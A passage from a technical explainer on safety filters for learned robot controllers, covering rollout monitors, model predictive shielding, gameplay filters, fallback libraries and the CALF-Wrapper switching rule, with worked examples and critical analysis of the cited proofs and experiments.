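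The better the base policy, the longer it takes to collect failures. If the policy fails in one run out of 1,000, engineers need about 59,000 runs to obtain 59 failures. Doing these runs on physical robots would be slow and expensive, and the switch would have to be off throughout. A simulator can produce that many runs cheaply, but the miss rate then applies only to the kinds of failure the simulator reproduces.

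## Simulating the fallback instead of trusting the estimate

Engineers can also use a rollout monitor, which runs a simulation before each of the robot's actions. The monitor copies the robot's current state into a model, applies the base policy's proposed action, and lets the fallback act for the rest of the simulated run, or rollout. The robot executes the proposed action only if the rollout ends safely; otherwise, the fallback takes over. Because the decision does not depend on a learned value, a critic's overestimate cannot cause a missed override, but an error in the model can.

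Simplex relies on a set of recoverable states worked out in advance, which is impractical for most robots. A rollout instead tests only the state the robot is about to enter. It also tests the fallback that will take over, so it avoids the mistake made by ReGuard's critic, which overestimated its own fallback. With a poor fallback, the monitor overrides earlier, but it still approves an action only if that fallback can recover afterward in the model.

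### When the check guarantees safety

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) describe the standard version of this check, model predictive shielding, and the argument for its safety in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the system from it to a known safe resting state within $N$ steps without a failure. Suppose the robot starts in a recoverable state. It executes the proposed action only if that action leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable because it lies on the fallback's path to safety. By induction, the robot never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the base policy proposes.

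Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes ten steps a second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. When it is 1.6 metres from the road, one more step would take it to 1.45 metres, and the simulated stop would end 5 centimetres into the road. The fallback therefore takes over at 1.6 metres and stops the robot 10 centimetres short of the road.

This argument needs a sound model. On wet pavement, the robot needs 3 metres to stop. A model of dry pavement would still produce the same simulation, and the robot would end up 1.4 metres into the road. A robot that relies on a learned world model is also subject to that model's errors, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

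The rollout must also end in a state that is known to be safe. A monitor that only looked for a failure within the next half second would approve the extra step, because after half a second of braking the simulated robot is still 0.79 metres from the road. But it needs another 0.84 metres to stop, so it would enter the road. When the monitor requires a safe end state, a horizon that is too short causes needless overrides instead of missed failures, because the simulation ends before the robot has stopped.

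A single rollout covers only one possible future, but wind, pushes and uneven ground can produce many. Guaranteeing safety requires limiting which disturbances are considered and checking all of those within the limit. *ISAACS* (2022), by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, simulates the fallback's path after one action of the base policy, surrounds the path with regions that contain every position the disturbances could cause, and checks these regions, enlarged by the robot's size, for collisions. Covering every disturbance makes the filter cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (2024), by Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, reports that Hsu and colleagues observed about five times as many overrides as with the least restrictive safe filter.

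### A direct comparison with a critic

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares value-based and rollout monitors on two tasks in which a simulated car learns to drive. In one, the car heads for a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it earns reward for following a circle quickly, also inside a wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation.

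Both monitors use a fallback trained together with a safety critic. The researchers chose the value-based monitor's switching threshold separately for each task by trying a range of values. The rollout monitor simulates up to 100 steps and approves the action if the car nearly stops without a violation. The researchers had not trained the fallback to stop, but it had learned to halt or turn on the spot near obstacles, so nearly stopping was a practical end state.

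Training with the rollout monitor produced no violations over five random seeds per task. Training with the value-based monitor produced some, which the paper attributes to approximation error in the critic, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods.

On the goal task, agents trained with the rollout monitor earned nearly the same returns as those trained with the other monitor. On the circle task, they learned faster and earned significantly more. The paper suggests that high speeds near the circle's edge often lead to crashes, so preventing them leaves more useful experience to learn from.

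The rollout monitor prevented every violation with essentially the same fallback, so the violations under the value-based monitor probably happened because it failed to override the policy when it needed to. But the test suits rollouts unusually well. The car is simulated, so the model can match its dynamics almost exactly, and a stationary car among fixed obstacles stays safe indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues build on this paper but check actions with a critic instead of a rollout. Their filter did not prevent every violation.

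### Rollouts against a trained opponent

Nguyen and colleagues built a gameplay filter for four-legged robots. They trained the fallback against an opponent that was itself trained to make the robot fall, and that could push the robot's body with up to 50 newtons. At run time, the filter runs a single simulation of one action from the base policy followed by the fallback, with the opponent pushing throughout. The base policy keeps control if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without any part other than its feet touching the ground.

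A single run against the worst possible opponent is enough, because a fallback that withstands that opponent also withstands every milder one. A trained opponent only approximates the worst case, so this filter gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for fewer overrides. As with the Go programs described earlier, a new opponent might find weaknesses in the fallback that did not show up in training.

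Even so, a trained opponent finds much harder cases than random sampling does. On the physical robot, a safety policy trained with random disturbances withstood pulls of only 43 to 72 newtons, depending on the direction, while one trained against the opponent withstood 100 to 150 newtons.

Nguyen and colleagues then had the robot walk to a goal while someone tugged at it, and across rough ground that it had not met in training. They compared the gameplay filter with a switch that used the critic's estimate:

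| Monitor | Runs without a fall, tugs | Steps overridden, tugs | Runs without a fall, rough ground | Steps overridden, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 17% | 10 of 10 | 19% |
| Critic | 4 of 10 | 10% | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| None | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 | – |

On rough ground, the gameplay filter prevented every fall with slightly fewer overrides than the critic, so greater caution alone cannot explain its success. Chance could easily explain the difference in falls under tugs, and the researchers warn that they couldn't reproduce identical conditions. Individual tugs provide more data. With the gameplay filter, the robot withstood 33 of the 35 tugs that were close to or below the 50 newtons used in training, compared with 10 of 15 with the critic. However, successful runs on rough ground took two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as without a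 filter.

In simulation, the researchers also varied the length of the rollout. When the filter required rollouts to end in a stable stance, the robot never fell at any rollout length, though short rollouts made the filter less efficient. When the filter checked only for falls during the rollout, short rollouts led to more falls than using no filter.

### A library of fallbacks

One fallback may not suit every situation. Braking that works on a dry road may fail on ice. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto et al., 2026) therefore simulates a library of fallbacks in parallel. For each one, the filter computes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and discards the fallback if that margin is not positive. Each remaining path defines a set of control inputs that do not use up its margin too quickly, a limit similar to the one imposed by the control barrier functions described earlier.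 The filter picks the path with the largest set and executes the input in that set closest to the base policy's.

In one simulation, a car drives at 10 metres per second onto black ice, where friction drops to a quarter of its normal value and one or two obstacles block lanes. Filters with a single fallback failed in 14 to 82 percent of 100 trials, depending on the filter and the fallback. With a library of fallbacks (braking, changing lanes left or right, and following the base policy), none of the trials failed. The filter received the correct friction value as soon as the car reached the ice, so the simulation tests how it handles a sudden change in conditions rather than an undetected model error.

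The rule for choosing among the fallbacks also mattered. When Kim and colleagues chose the one requiring the smallest immediate correction, 34 percent of the trials on ice failed. They suggest this rule can keep the vehicle on its planned course until it has too little time or space to escape.

They also flew a simulated drone through a warehouse with 45 moving obstacles, using fallbacks that fly in evenly spaced directions plus two others. Over 100 trials for each setting, a larger library led to fewer failures at a modest cost in time:

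| Directions in the library | Trials that failed | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 13 ms |
| 16 | 5% | 16 ms |
| 64 | 0% | 23 ms |

The other filters failed in 68 to 85 percent of trials. A hundred trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

Each rollout shows only that its fallback stays safe for the simulated period, which was four seconds in the warehouse. To prove lasting safety, Kim and colleagues also assume that every fallback ends in a known safe set, the barrier constraints are valid, and the dynamics and obstacles do not change. A larger library also makes it more likely that an inaccurate model will rate a dangerous path as safe.

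### Planning the recovery with a learned value

A fallback that only stops the robot can keep it safe but prevent it from finishing its task. In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. Each time it tried to enter the first opening, the ordinary shield pushed it back, and by the end of training most agents could not get through.

Their dynamic version uses the same safety check but replaces the fallback's action with a planned one. When the check rejects the proposed action, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

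$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

using only states from which the ordinary fallback could still recover. The robot executes the first action and checks again at the next step. If the planner finds no suitable sequence, the ordinary fallback takes over. The model supplies the rewards for the first $n$ steps, and the learned value $\hat Q$ estimates what follows. This value ranks plans that have already passed the safety check, so an error in it can cost reward but cannot make an unsafe plan acceptable.

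The bound on this loss follows from the same formula. Let $B$ be the largest error of $\hat Q$ in any state the system can reach in $n$ steps, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the amount by which the planner's search falls short of the best score. If $a$ is the planned action, then

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le 2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m,$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. The left-hand side is the regret, the return lost by taking this action even if the agent acts perfectly afterwards.

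The first $n$ rewards in a plan's score are exact, so only the last term can be wrong, by at most $B\gamma^n$. The factor of 2 arises because, in the worst case, the chosen plan's score is too high by this amount and the best plan's score is too low by the same amount. The argument also assumes that the planner could have chosen the best plan, so the bound compares the planned action with the best plan that keeps the fallback available, which may earn less than a riskier one.

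A longer horizon reduces the influence of $\hat Q$, but slowly if the discount factor is close to 1. Suppose $B$ is 10 and the search is perfect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound falls from 11.8 with five steps to 2.4 with twenty. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it only falls from 19.0 to 16.4, and halving the original error takes 69 steps. An exhaustive search that deep is infeasible because the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The largest error may also grow with the horizon, because the system can reach more states.

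With a five-step horizon, the dynamic version still did much better than the ordinary shield. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, average overrides per episode fell from 90 to 21. On the hardest version of the rotating walls, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0 for one of the two robots tested. Early in training, when the value estimates were poor, the robot sometimes retreated from the second wall and got stuck there for a while. A planner that looked only one step ahead did not work, so the learned value could not replace planning.

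### Extending a checked value to nearby states

A rollout gives the margin for one state and one action. To extend the result to nearby cases, engineers need a limit on how quickly the margin can change. If the margin is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, moving a distance $d$ changes it by at most $Ld$.

Kim and colleagues apply this to the true margin. Suppose some manoeuvre would keep the robot 0.5 metres from every obstacle, and a fallback in the library always stays within 0.4 metres of that manoeuvre's path. Distance to an obstacle has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the fallback keeps at least 0.1 metres from every obstacle. Their theorem generalises this argument to show when a library is dense enough to contain a safe path. At run time, the filter simulates the available paths directly instead of using the theorem.

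Extending a critic's estimate requires two constants. Let $x$ be a state and action that engineers have checked by simulation, and $y$ a nearby one. If the estimate $\hat Q$ has the constant $L$ and the true margin $Q$ has the constant $K$, then

$$|\hat Q(y)-Q(y)| \le |\hat Q(x)-Q(x)| + (L+K)\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

With an error of 0.05 at $x$, constants of 2.5 and 1, and a distance of 0.1, the error at $y$ is at most 0.40. Any estimate above 0.40 at $y$ guarantees a positive margin. Engineers can limit $L$ through the network's design, but $K$ depends on the physical system. There may be no finite $K$ when a tiny movement determines whether a grasp holds or slips.

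*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) limits only the critic's Lipschitz constant, $L$. If the estimate at a point is 0.5 and $L$ is 2.5, every estimate within a distance of 0.2 is at least zero. But if the true margin at that point is −0.5, the estimate is wrong, and the limit keeps nearby estimates from falling below zero even where the true margin is negative.

### What TAIL-Safe proves and what it measures

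TAIL-Safe protects a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by imitation. Its margin combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data and how well the gripper is placed. Ahmed and Begum trained a critic to estimate the lowest margin along the rest of the run, using about 500 simulated runs per task, of which roughly 40 percent failed. When the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the system adjusts the action in small steps, in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, until the estimate reaches zero or it has taken ten steps.

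The paper proves that each step has a fixed length $\eta$ and, under certain conditions, raises the estimate by at least

$$\eta\left(g - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the length of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.05$, $L = 2.5$ and $g = 0.8$, the estimate rises by at least 0.037 per step. However, the proof needs a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, whereas the paper states a limit only on how quickly the estimate changes. A function can satisfy the second limit without the first. Even a corrected proof would show only that the critic's estimate rises, not that the robot becomes safer. Ahmed and Begum do not claim that the arm will stay within a safe set, and call their set of approved actions empirical.

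The Lipschitz constant of 2.5 is also based on measurement. Among 10,000 random pairs of nearby inputs, the estimate changed by at most 2.31 times the distance between the inputs, but other pairs could have a higher ratio. According to the paper, the design limits the amplification of each layer to 1. That would keep the ratio for the whole network at or below 1, so the measured 2.31 suggests that the limit did not hold exactly.

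On the two tasks tested, success rose from 20–25 percent to 100 percent, in 200 simulated and 50 physical runs per task. Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 94 percent. On held-out data, the critic rated 0.84 percent of unsafe cases as safe. Smoothness alone explains little of the success. In a separate test, smoothness raised the share of successful corrections from 20 to 35 percent, and adding a training term that made the estimate slope towards demonstrated actions raised that share to 100 percent.

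These results apply to objects displaced by up to 5 centimetres and rotated by up to 30 degrees. The estimates became unreliable beyond that range. The simulator also predicted success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed on the physical robot, so the critic's estimates may be too high near contact.

### The cost of simulation

TAIL-Safe's critic and correction take 2.8 milliseconds per decision. The largest library that Kim and colleagues tested took 23 milliseconds per decision on a laptop. The planner that Banerjee and colleagues used took 0.4 seconds whenever the check rejected an action, though their code was unoptimised. Bolla's exact-simulator filter took 5 to 8 seconds when an action was rejected.

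If a rollout is slow, the robot may have left the simulated state by the time the result arrives. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels 0.6 metres in 0.4 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues account for this delay by using each rollout's result to decide who controls the next block of steps, while another rollout runs in the background.

With faster computers, the planner would still need a perfect, deterministic model. Kim and colleagues also assume that the robot's map already allows for sensor errors.

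*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) moves the simulated contest into training. An opponent disturbs the predictions of a learned world model while a safety critic and a fallback learn to handle the disturbances, and each imagined run ends when it reaches states that the training data do not cover. The robot needs no opponent or long rollout at run time, but the decision to override again depends on a learned value.

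## A switch whose guarantee survives a wrong value function

A rollout monitor depends on an accurate model, and most critic-based switches depend on an accurate critic. Bolychev and colleagues designed a switch, the CALF-Wrapper, whose main guarantee depends on neither. It uses the base policy's own critic, but the system eventually reaches its goal even if that critic is wrong. The wrapper limits how many times the base policy can act, so the fallback eventually takes permanent control. This guarantee does not cover how the system behaves before then.

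### Critic as Lyapunov Function

The name comes from an earlier method for agents that learn while they act, described in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024). Under the best policy, a perfect estimate of future cost keeps falling, as a Lyapunov function does. A learned critic's estimate may not, so CALF forces it to fall.

After each step, the algorithm searches for new critic weights that fit the recent data and put the current estimate at least $\bar\nu$ below the last accepted one. The estimate must also stay between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the target. If the algorithm finds such weights, it accepts them and the agent acts. Otherwise, it keeps the old weights and the fallback acts.

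Because the estimated cost can't fall below zero, an initial estimate of 100 with $\bar\nu = 1$ allows about 100 successful updates. After that, only the fallback acts. This limit is essential because switching arbitrarily between two controllers may never reach the goal, even if each would reach it alone, as Osinenko and colleagues point out.

They simulated a wheeled robot with a high-cost zone near its path. Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target, and in its best episodes it drove around the zone, which its fallback did not take into account. SARSA, the standard learning method that CALF builds on, never reached the target. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to random dynamics and includes tests on a physical TurtleBot3. With few training episodes, the method achieved a lower total cost than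 the learning algorithm PPO.

### The switching rule

The CALF-Wrapper keeps the limit but drops the learning. The base policy and its critic $\hat V$, which estimates expected return, stay fixed. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts at the estimate for the first state. At each step it draws a random number $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and applies

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}} & \text{if } \hat V(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu \ \text{ or } \ u_t < \rho_t,\\ \pi_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

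When the estimate exceeds the reference by at least $\nu$, the reference is set to the new estimate. Otherwise it stays the same, even if the random draw lets the base policy act. The acceptance probability is $\rho_t = p\lambda^t$, where $p$ is the initial trust in the base policy and $\lambda < 1$ determines how slowly it decays.

Suppose $\nu$ is 1 and the reference is −50. If the next estimate is −48.5, the base policy takes the next action and the reference rises to −48.5. If the following estimate is −48, the improvement of 0.5 is less than $\nu$, so the fallback acts unless the random draw selects the base policy. A drop to −60 followed by a recovery to −49 would not count as an improvement either, because −49 is still below the reference.

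Under this rule, a rising value estimate counts as a sign that the run is going well, even if the fallback produced the rise. The rule does not estimate the risk of failure or the gap between the two policies. If the base policy is holding the system steady in an excellent state, the switch still hands control to the fallback, because the value estimate is not rising.

### Why the base policy acts only finitely often

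The proof counts the base policy's actions. Each action that the critic triggers raises the reference by at least $\nu$. If the critic's estimates never exceed some number $\bar v$, the count of such actions is at most

$$\frac{\bar v - \hat V(s_0)}{\nu}.$$

The expected number of random acceptances is at most the sum of the acceptance probabilities, $p/(1-\lambda)$, which is finite. Both counts are therefore finite with probability 1, so from some step on, the fallback always controls the system. If the fallback reaches the goal from any state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so does the switched system.

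The last step needs care because nobody can know at the time that an action was the base policy's last. Learning that the estimate never improves again also gives information about how the run went, so we can't treat the rest as an ordinary fallback run. In their November 2026 revision, Bolychev and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a step $k$. The probability that a run uses only the fallback from step $k$ onwards and misses the goal is at most $\varepsilon$. As $k$ grows, the probability that only the fallback acts from step $k$ onwards approaches 1, so the overall probability of missing the goal is also at most $\varepsilon$.

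The proof uses only the upper limit on the critic's estimates, so the guarantee would hold even if a die roll replaced each estimate. With $\nu = 1$, rolls can exceed the previous highest roll at most five times, so the fallback would still take over permanently. SAILR's bound, by contrast, gets weaker as the critic's inconsistency grows.

A trained network's estimates may have no upper limit, so the revised version caps them. For example, if every reward is zero or negative, no true value exceeds zero, so the revised version can safely replace any positive estimate with zero.

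### The fallback must work from every state

The theorem's guarantee relies on the fallback rather than on an accurate critic. The fallback must be able to reach the goal from every state, including any that the base policy might lead to. Unlike Simplex, the CALF-Wrapper doesn't have to keep the system within a set of recoverable states, because its theorem assumes that every state is recoverable.

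This assumption is even stronger than the definition suggests. A fallback whose behaviour depends only on the current state, like those in the theorem, must reach the goal with probability 1, even though the allowance $\varepsilon$ seems to permit occasional failures. By Lévy's zero–one law, a run that fails for good would have to pass through states from which the chance of success gets arbitrarily close to zero, but the definition requires that chance to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every state.

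A pendulum that can't break may satisfy this condition, but the delivery robot does not, because no fallback can complete the delivery after a van has crushed the robot. The theorem therefore does not cover tasks in which a single action can do irreparable damage, where a missed override matters most.

One of the original test tasks did not satisfy the condition either. In the 2025 version of the cart-pole task, an episode ended if the cart moved more than 5 metres from the centre, or if the cart or pole moved too fast. No fallback can reach the goal once the episode has ended. The revised tests no longer end episodes this way.

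### Bounds on overshoot and reaching time

Eventual success may take arbitrarily long, and the system may first move far away from its goal. A second theorem in the 2025 paper therefore bounds the overshoot and the reaching time, under three extra conditions:

- The wrapper allows no random acceptance in states whose estimate is below that of the starting state.
- The critic is continuous, and the states with estimates above any given level lie in a bounded region.
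- One function $\beta(d,t)$ limits the distance from the goal after $t$ steps of the fallback, for every starting distance $d$, and this limit shrinks to zero over time.

Under the first two conditions, the base policy can act only in a bounded region. One action can take the system only a limited distance outside that region, and $\beta$ limits how much further the system can move once the fallback takes over.

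The argument about time also relies on counting. If the base policy acts at most $m$ times, its actions split the run into at most $m+1$ stretches under the fallback. If the fallback needs $\ell$ uninterrupted steps to get close to the goal, then any run of $(m+1)\ell$ actions contains a stretch of at least $\ell$ fallback steps.

The 2025 proof had a gap because it counted the fallback's chance of overshooting its limit only once. The fallback starts afresh each time the base policy interrupts it. If each start independently has a 0.01 probability of overshooting, the chance of at least one overshoot in 100 starts is 63 percent.

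In the revision, Bolychev and colleagues instead assume that $\beta$ limits the fallback's average distance from the goal. The switched system's average distance at any step is then at most

$$\delta + C\,\beta(\delta,0), \qquad C = 1 + \tau + \sum_t \rho_t,$$

where $\tau$ is the maximum number of critic-triggered actions (at least 1) and $\delta$ is the largest distance at the start or around any base-policy action. The bound now grows with the number of times the base policy may act. An alternative theorem keeps a fixed limit on the overshoot, but only for a fallback that never exceeds its own limit.

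These bounds hold even when the critic is inaccurate, but their tightness depends on its estimates. A critic that assigns high values to states far from the goal enlarges the region where the base policy may act, which loosens the bounds.

### Thousands of permitted actions in a 200-step test

The original experiments used $\nu = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9999$. If the critic's estimates span 100 units, the proof allows up to 10,000 improvements. With an initial acceptance probability of 0.95, the acceptance probabilities add up to

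$$\frac{0.95}{1-0.9999} = 9{,}500,$$

so the proof also allows for an average of 9,500 random acceptances. The pendulum episodes lasted 200 steps and the cart-pole episodes 1,000, so the base policy could act throughout either without coming near these limits.

The decay had barely begun by the end of an episode:

| Mode | Initial acceptance probability | Sum over an endless run | Sum over 200 steps | Sum over 1,000 steps |
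|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 5,000 | 99 | 476 |
| Brave | 0.95 | 9,500 | 188 | 904 |

In the Brave mode, it takes about 121,000 steps to be 95 percent sure that no more random acceptances will occur. The pendulum runs at 20 steps a second, so this is over an hour and a half, while an episode lasts ten seconds.

The second theorem's bounds are equally loose at these settings. If the fallback needs 100 uninterrupted steps, 10,000 improvements alone allow a reaching time of about a million steps, or nearly 14 hours. With 9,500 random acceptances as well, $C$ is 19,501. Since $\beta(\delta,0)$ is at least $\delta$, a $\delta$ of one metre gives a bound on the average distance of at least 19.5 kilometres.

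### Pendulum and cart-pole results

In both tasks, the controller had to swing a pole upright and balance it. Bolychev and colleagues trained the base policies with PPO and saved versions from early, middle and late training. The fallbacks combined two conventional controllers, one that adds energy to swing the pole up and one that balances it. The researchers ran 30 trials per setting.

The Conservative mode reached the goal in every trial and earned more reward than the fallback alone, but it earned less than the bolder modes with base policies from the middle and end of training. The Balanced mode did poorly with early base policies but improved with later ones. The Brave mode earned about as much reward as the base policy at every stage, and with late policies it also reached the goal in every trial.

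With early and mid-training policies, the Balanced and Brave modes sometimes fell short of 100 percent success. Bolychev and colleagues explain that the theorem can require more steps than an episode contains. This reconciles the failures with the theorem, but it also means the theorem does not explain the successes. Even in the Conservative mode, the proof would have allowed the base policy to act at almost every step. On the cart-pole, episodes that ended early may also have contributed to the failures.

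*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), which studies a similar switch, gives a practical reason why the fallback can help much sooner than the proof requires. Once the critic's estimates level off, they no longer trigger the learned policy at every step, and the fallback can correct that policy's poor actions. This depends on how the estimates change during a run, as well as on their having an upper limit.

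### Larger tests with a faster decay

The 2026 revision ties the decay to episode length. In its Guarded mode, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for 200-step episodes, so the acceptance probabilities add up to only 20 and are close to zero before the end. The fallback also always acts once the system is in the goal set, so the base policy can't take it out again. The Almost Open mode keeps the acceptance probability above 0.9 throughout a 200-step episode.

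Bolychev and colleagues tested six modes on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per setting. In one of the new tasks, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface and loses extra reward in a contaminated zone. Its fallback ignores the zone and heads straight for the opening. The table gives the average return and the share of trials that ended in the goal set, for a weak and a strong version of each base policy:

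| Controller | Pendulum, weak | Pendulum, strong | Vehicle, weak | Vehicle, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373; 100% | −373; 100% | −660; 100% | −660; 100% |
| Conservative | −372; 100% | −215; 100% | −1,148; 100% | −560; 100% |
| Guarded | −376; 100% | −203; 100% | −1,889; 100% | −498; 100% |
| Almost Open | −1,051; 2% | −306; 84% | −5,647; 10% | −537; 100% |
| Base policy alone | −1,096; 0% | −341; 77% | −5,824; 5% | −539; 100% |

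The Conservative and Guarded modes reached the goal in every trial on all four tasks, whatever the quality of the base policy. With a strong base policy, Guarded also got more reward than either policy alone on both tasks in the table. A switch between two policies can therefore outperform both, for example by using the base policy for the approach and the fallback for the final balancing.

An agent can also learn to reach the goal without a switch. Four agents trained with a limit on the probability of missing the goal eventually reached it in 99 to 100 percent of trials, though two of them almost never did early in training. The wrapper, by contrast, works immediately with a poorly trained agent, and it takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor.

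### Reaching the goal is not the same as avoiding harm

The guarantee covers where the system ends up but not what happens on the way. The underwater vehicle can spend a long time in the contaminated zone before reaching the surface and still count as a success. With the weak base policy, the Guarded mode reached the opening every time, but its return was nearly three times as negative as the fallback's.

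The 2025 paper describes its modes as trading performance against safety. The revision replaces "safety" in that description with the goal-reaching property and states that neither the theory nor the experiments establish collision avoidance or any other safety property. It leaves a version that also respects safety limits to future work.

Return is also a poor guide to whether the system reaches its goal. In another of the four tasks, a mobile robot earns a bonus for catching a moving treasure on its way to the goal. With the strong base policy, a mode that gave the base policy at least half of the steps reached the goal in 98 percent of trials, while a mode that gave it at least 70 percent did so in only 6 percent. (These shares ignore the fallback's automatic control in the goal set.) The average returns were 34.3 and 34.0, so even a perfect estimate of return would hardly have distinguished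 the two modes.

### What a wrong critic still costs

A wrong critic can let the base policy keep making mistakes for a long time. Suppose the delivery robot drives away from its goal, but the critic's estimate rises by 0.01 at each step. With $\nu = 0.01$ and a range of 100 units, the base policy can keep control for 10,000 steps. At ten steps a second and 1.5 metres a second, the robot travels 1,500 metres in the wrong direction before the fallback takes over. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the fallback can still bring the robot back.

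The opposite error is a single estimate that is far too high. The reference rises to that value and never comes down, so the critic may not trigger any more actions from the base policy, which can mean needless overrides for the rest of the run.

Bolychev and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the critic's estimates in the Conservative mode, using the strong base policies. The system still reached the goal in every trial on all four tasks. With the largest noise, 200 times $\nu$, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, close to the fallback's −660, and the treasure-collecting robot's fell from 23.4 to −22.3, close to the fallback's −30. These drops would be expected if occasional high estimates raised the reference and kept the system from using the base policy. Returns hardly changed on the pendulum and cart-pole.

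Noise at 200 times the threshold $\nu$ produced a typical error of only 3 to 10 units of reward, because $\nu$ was 0.016 to 0.051 in these tasks. The noise also changed at every step, unlike an error that consistently makes a bad route look better. The weak base policies are a harder test because their critics came from the same early stage of training. On the underwater task, the Conservative mode used the weak base policy for only about 11 percent of actions, yet its return was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback. The experiment does not show how much of this loss came from the critic and how much from the base policy.

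A larger $\nu$ limits the damage by requiring bigger improvements, but it also excludes more of a good base policy's actions. Bolychev and colleagues suggest setting $\nu$ to the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the goal set. When they raised it to 16 times this value, returns on the underwater and treasure tasks began to fall clearly. An infinite threshold removes the critic's influence and, in the Conservative mode, makes the agent follow only the fallback.

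### Performance is not part of the guarantee

The 2025 abstract presents preserved or improved performance as part of what the analysis proves, but neither theorem concerns return. The proof also undermines this claim for long enough runs, because it implies that the fallback, which is the weaker policy, eventually takes permanent control of any task that never ends. This happens even if the base policy and the critic are both perfect.

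The revised abstract omits this claim, and the new experiments show why it would not hold in general. With strong base policies, the wrapper earned significantly more than the base policy in 11 of 24 comparisons and significantly less in one. With weak base policies, it earned significantly less than the fallback alone in 15 of 24 comparisons and more in one. An engineer who already has a reliable fallback may therefore lose performance by adding a poorly trained agent.

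*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) proves a bound on lost performance for linear systems with unknown dynamics. Its learned controller acts only when a certification condition guarantees that the controller will stabilise the system. The number of fallback steps grows more slowly than any positive power of the running time, so the learned controller chooses most of the actions in the long run. The CALF-Wrapper does not need to certify its base policy, but it must eventually stop using that policy, however good the policy is.
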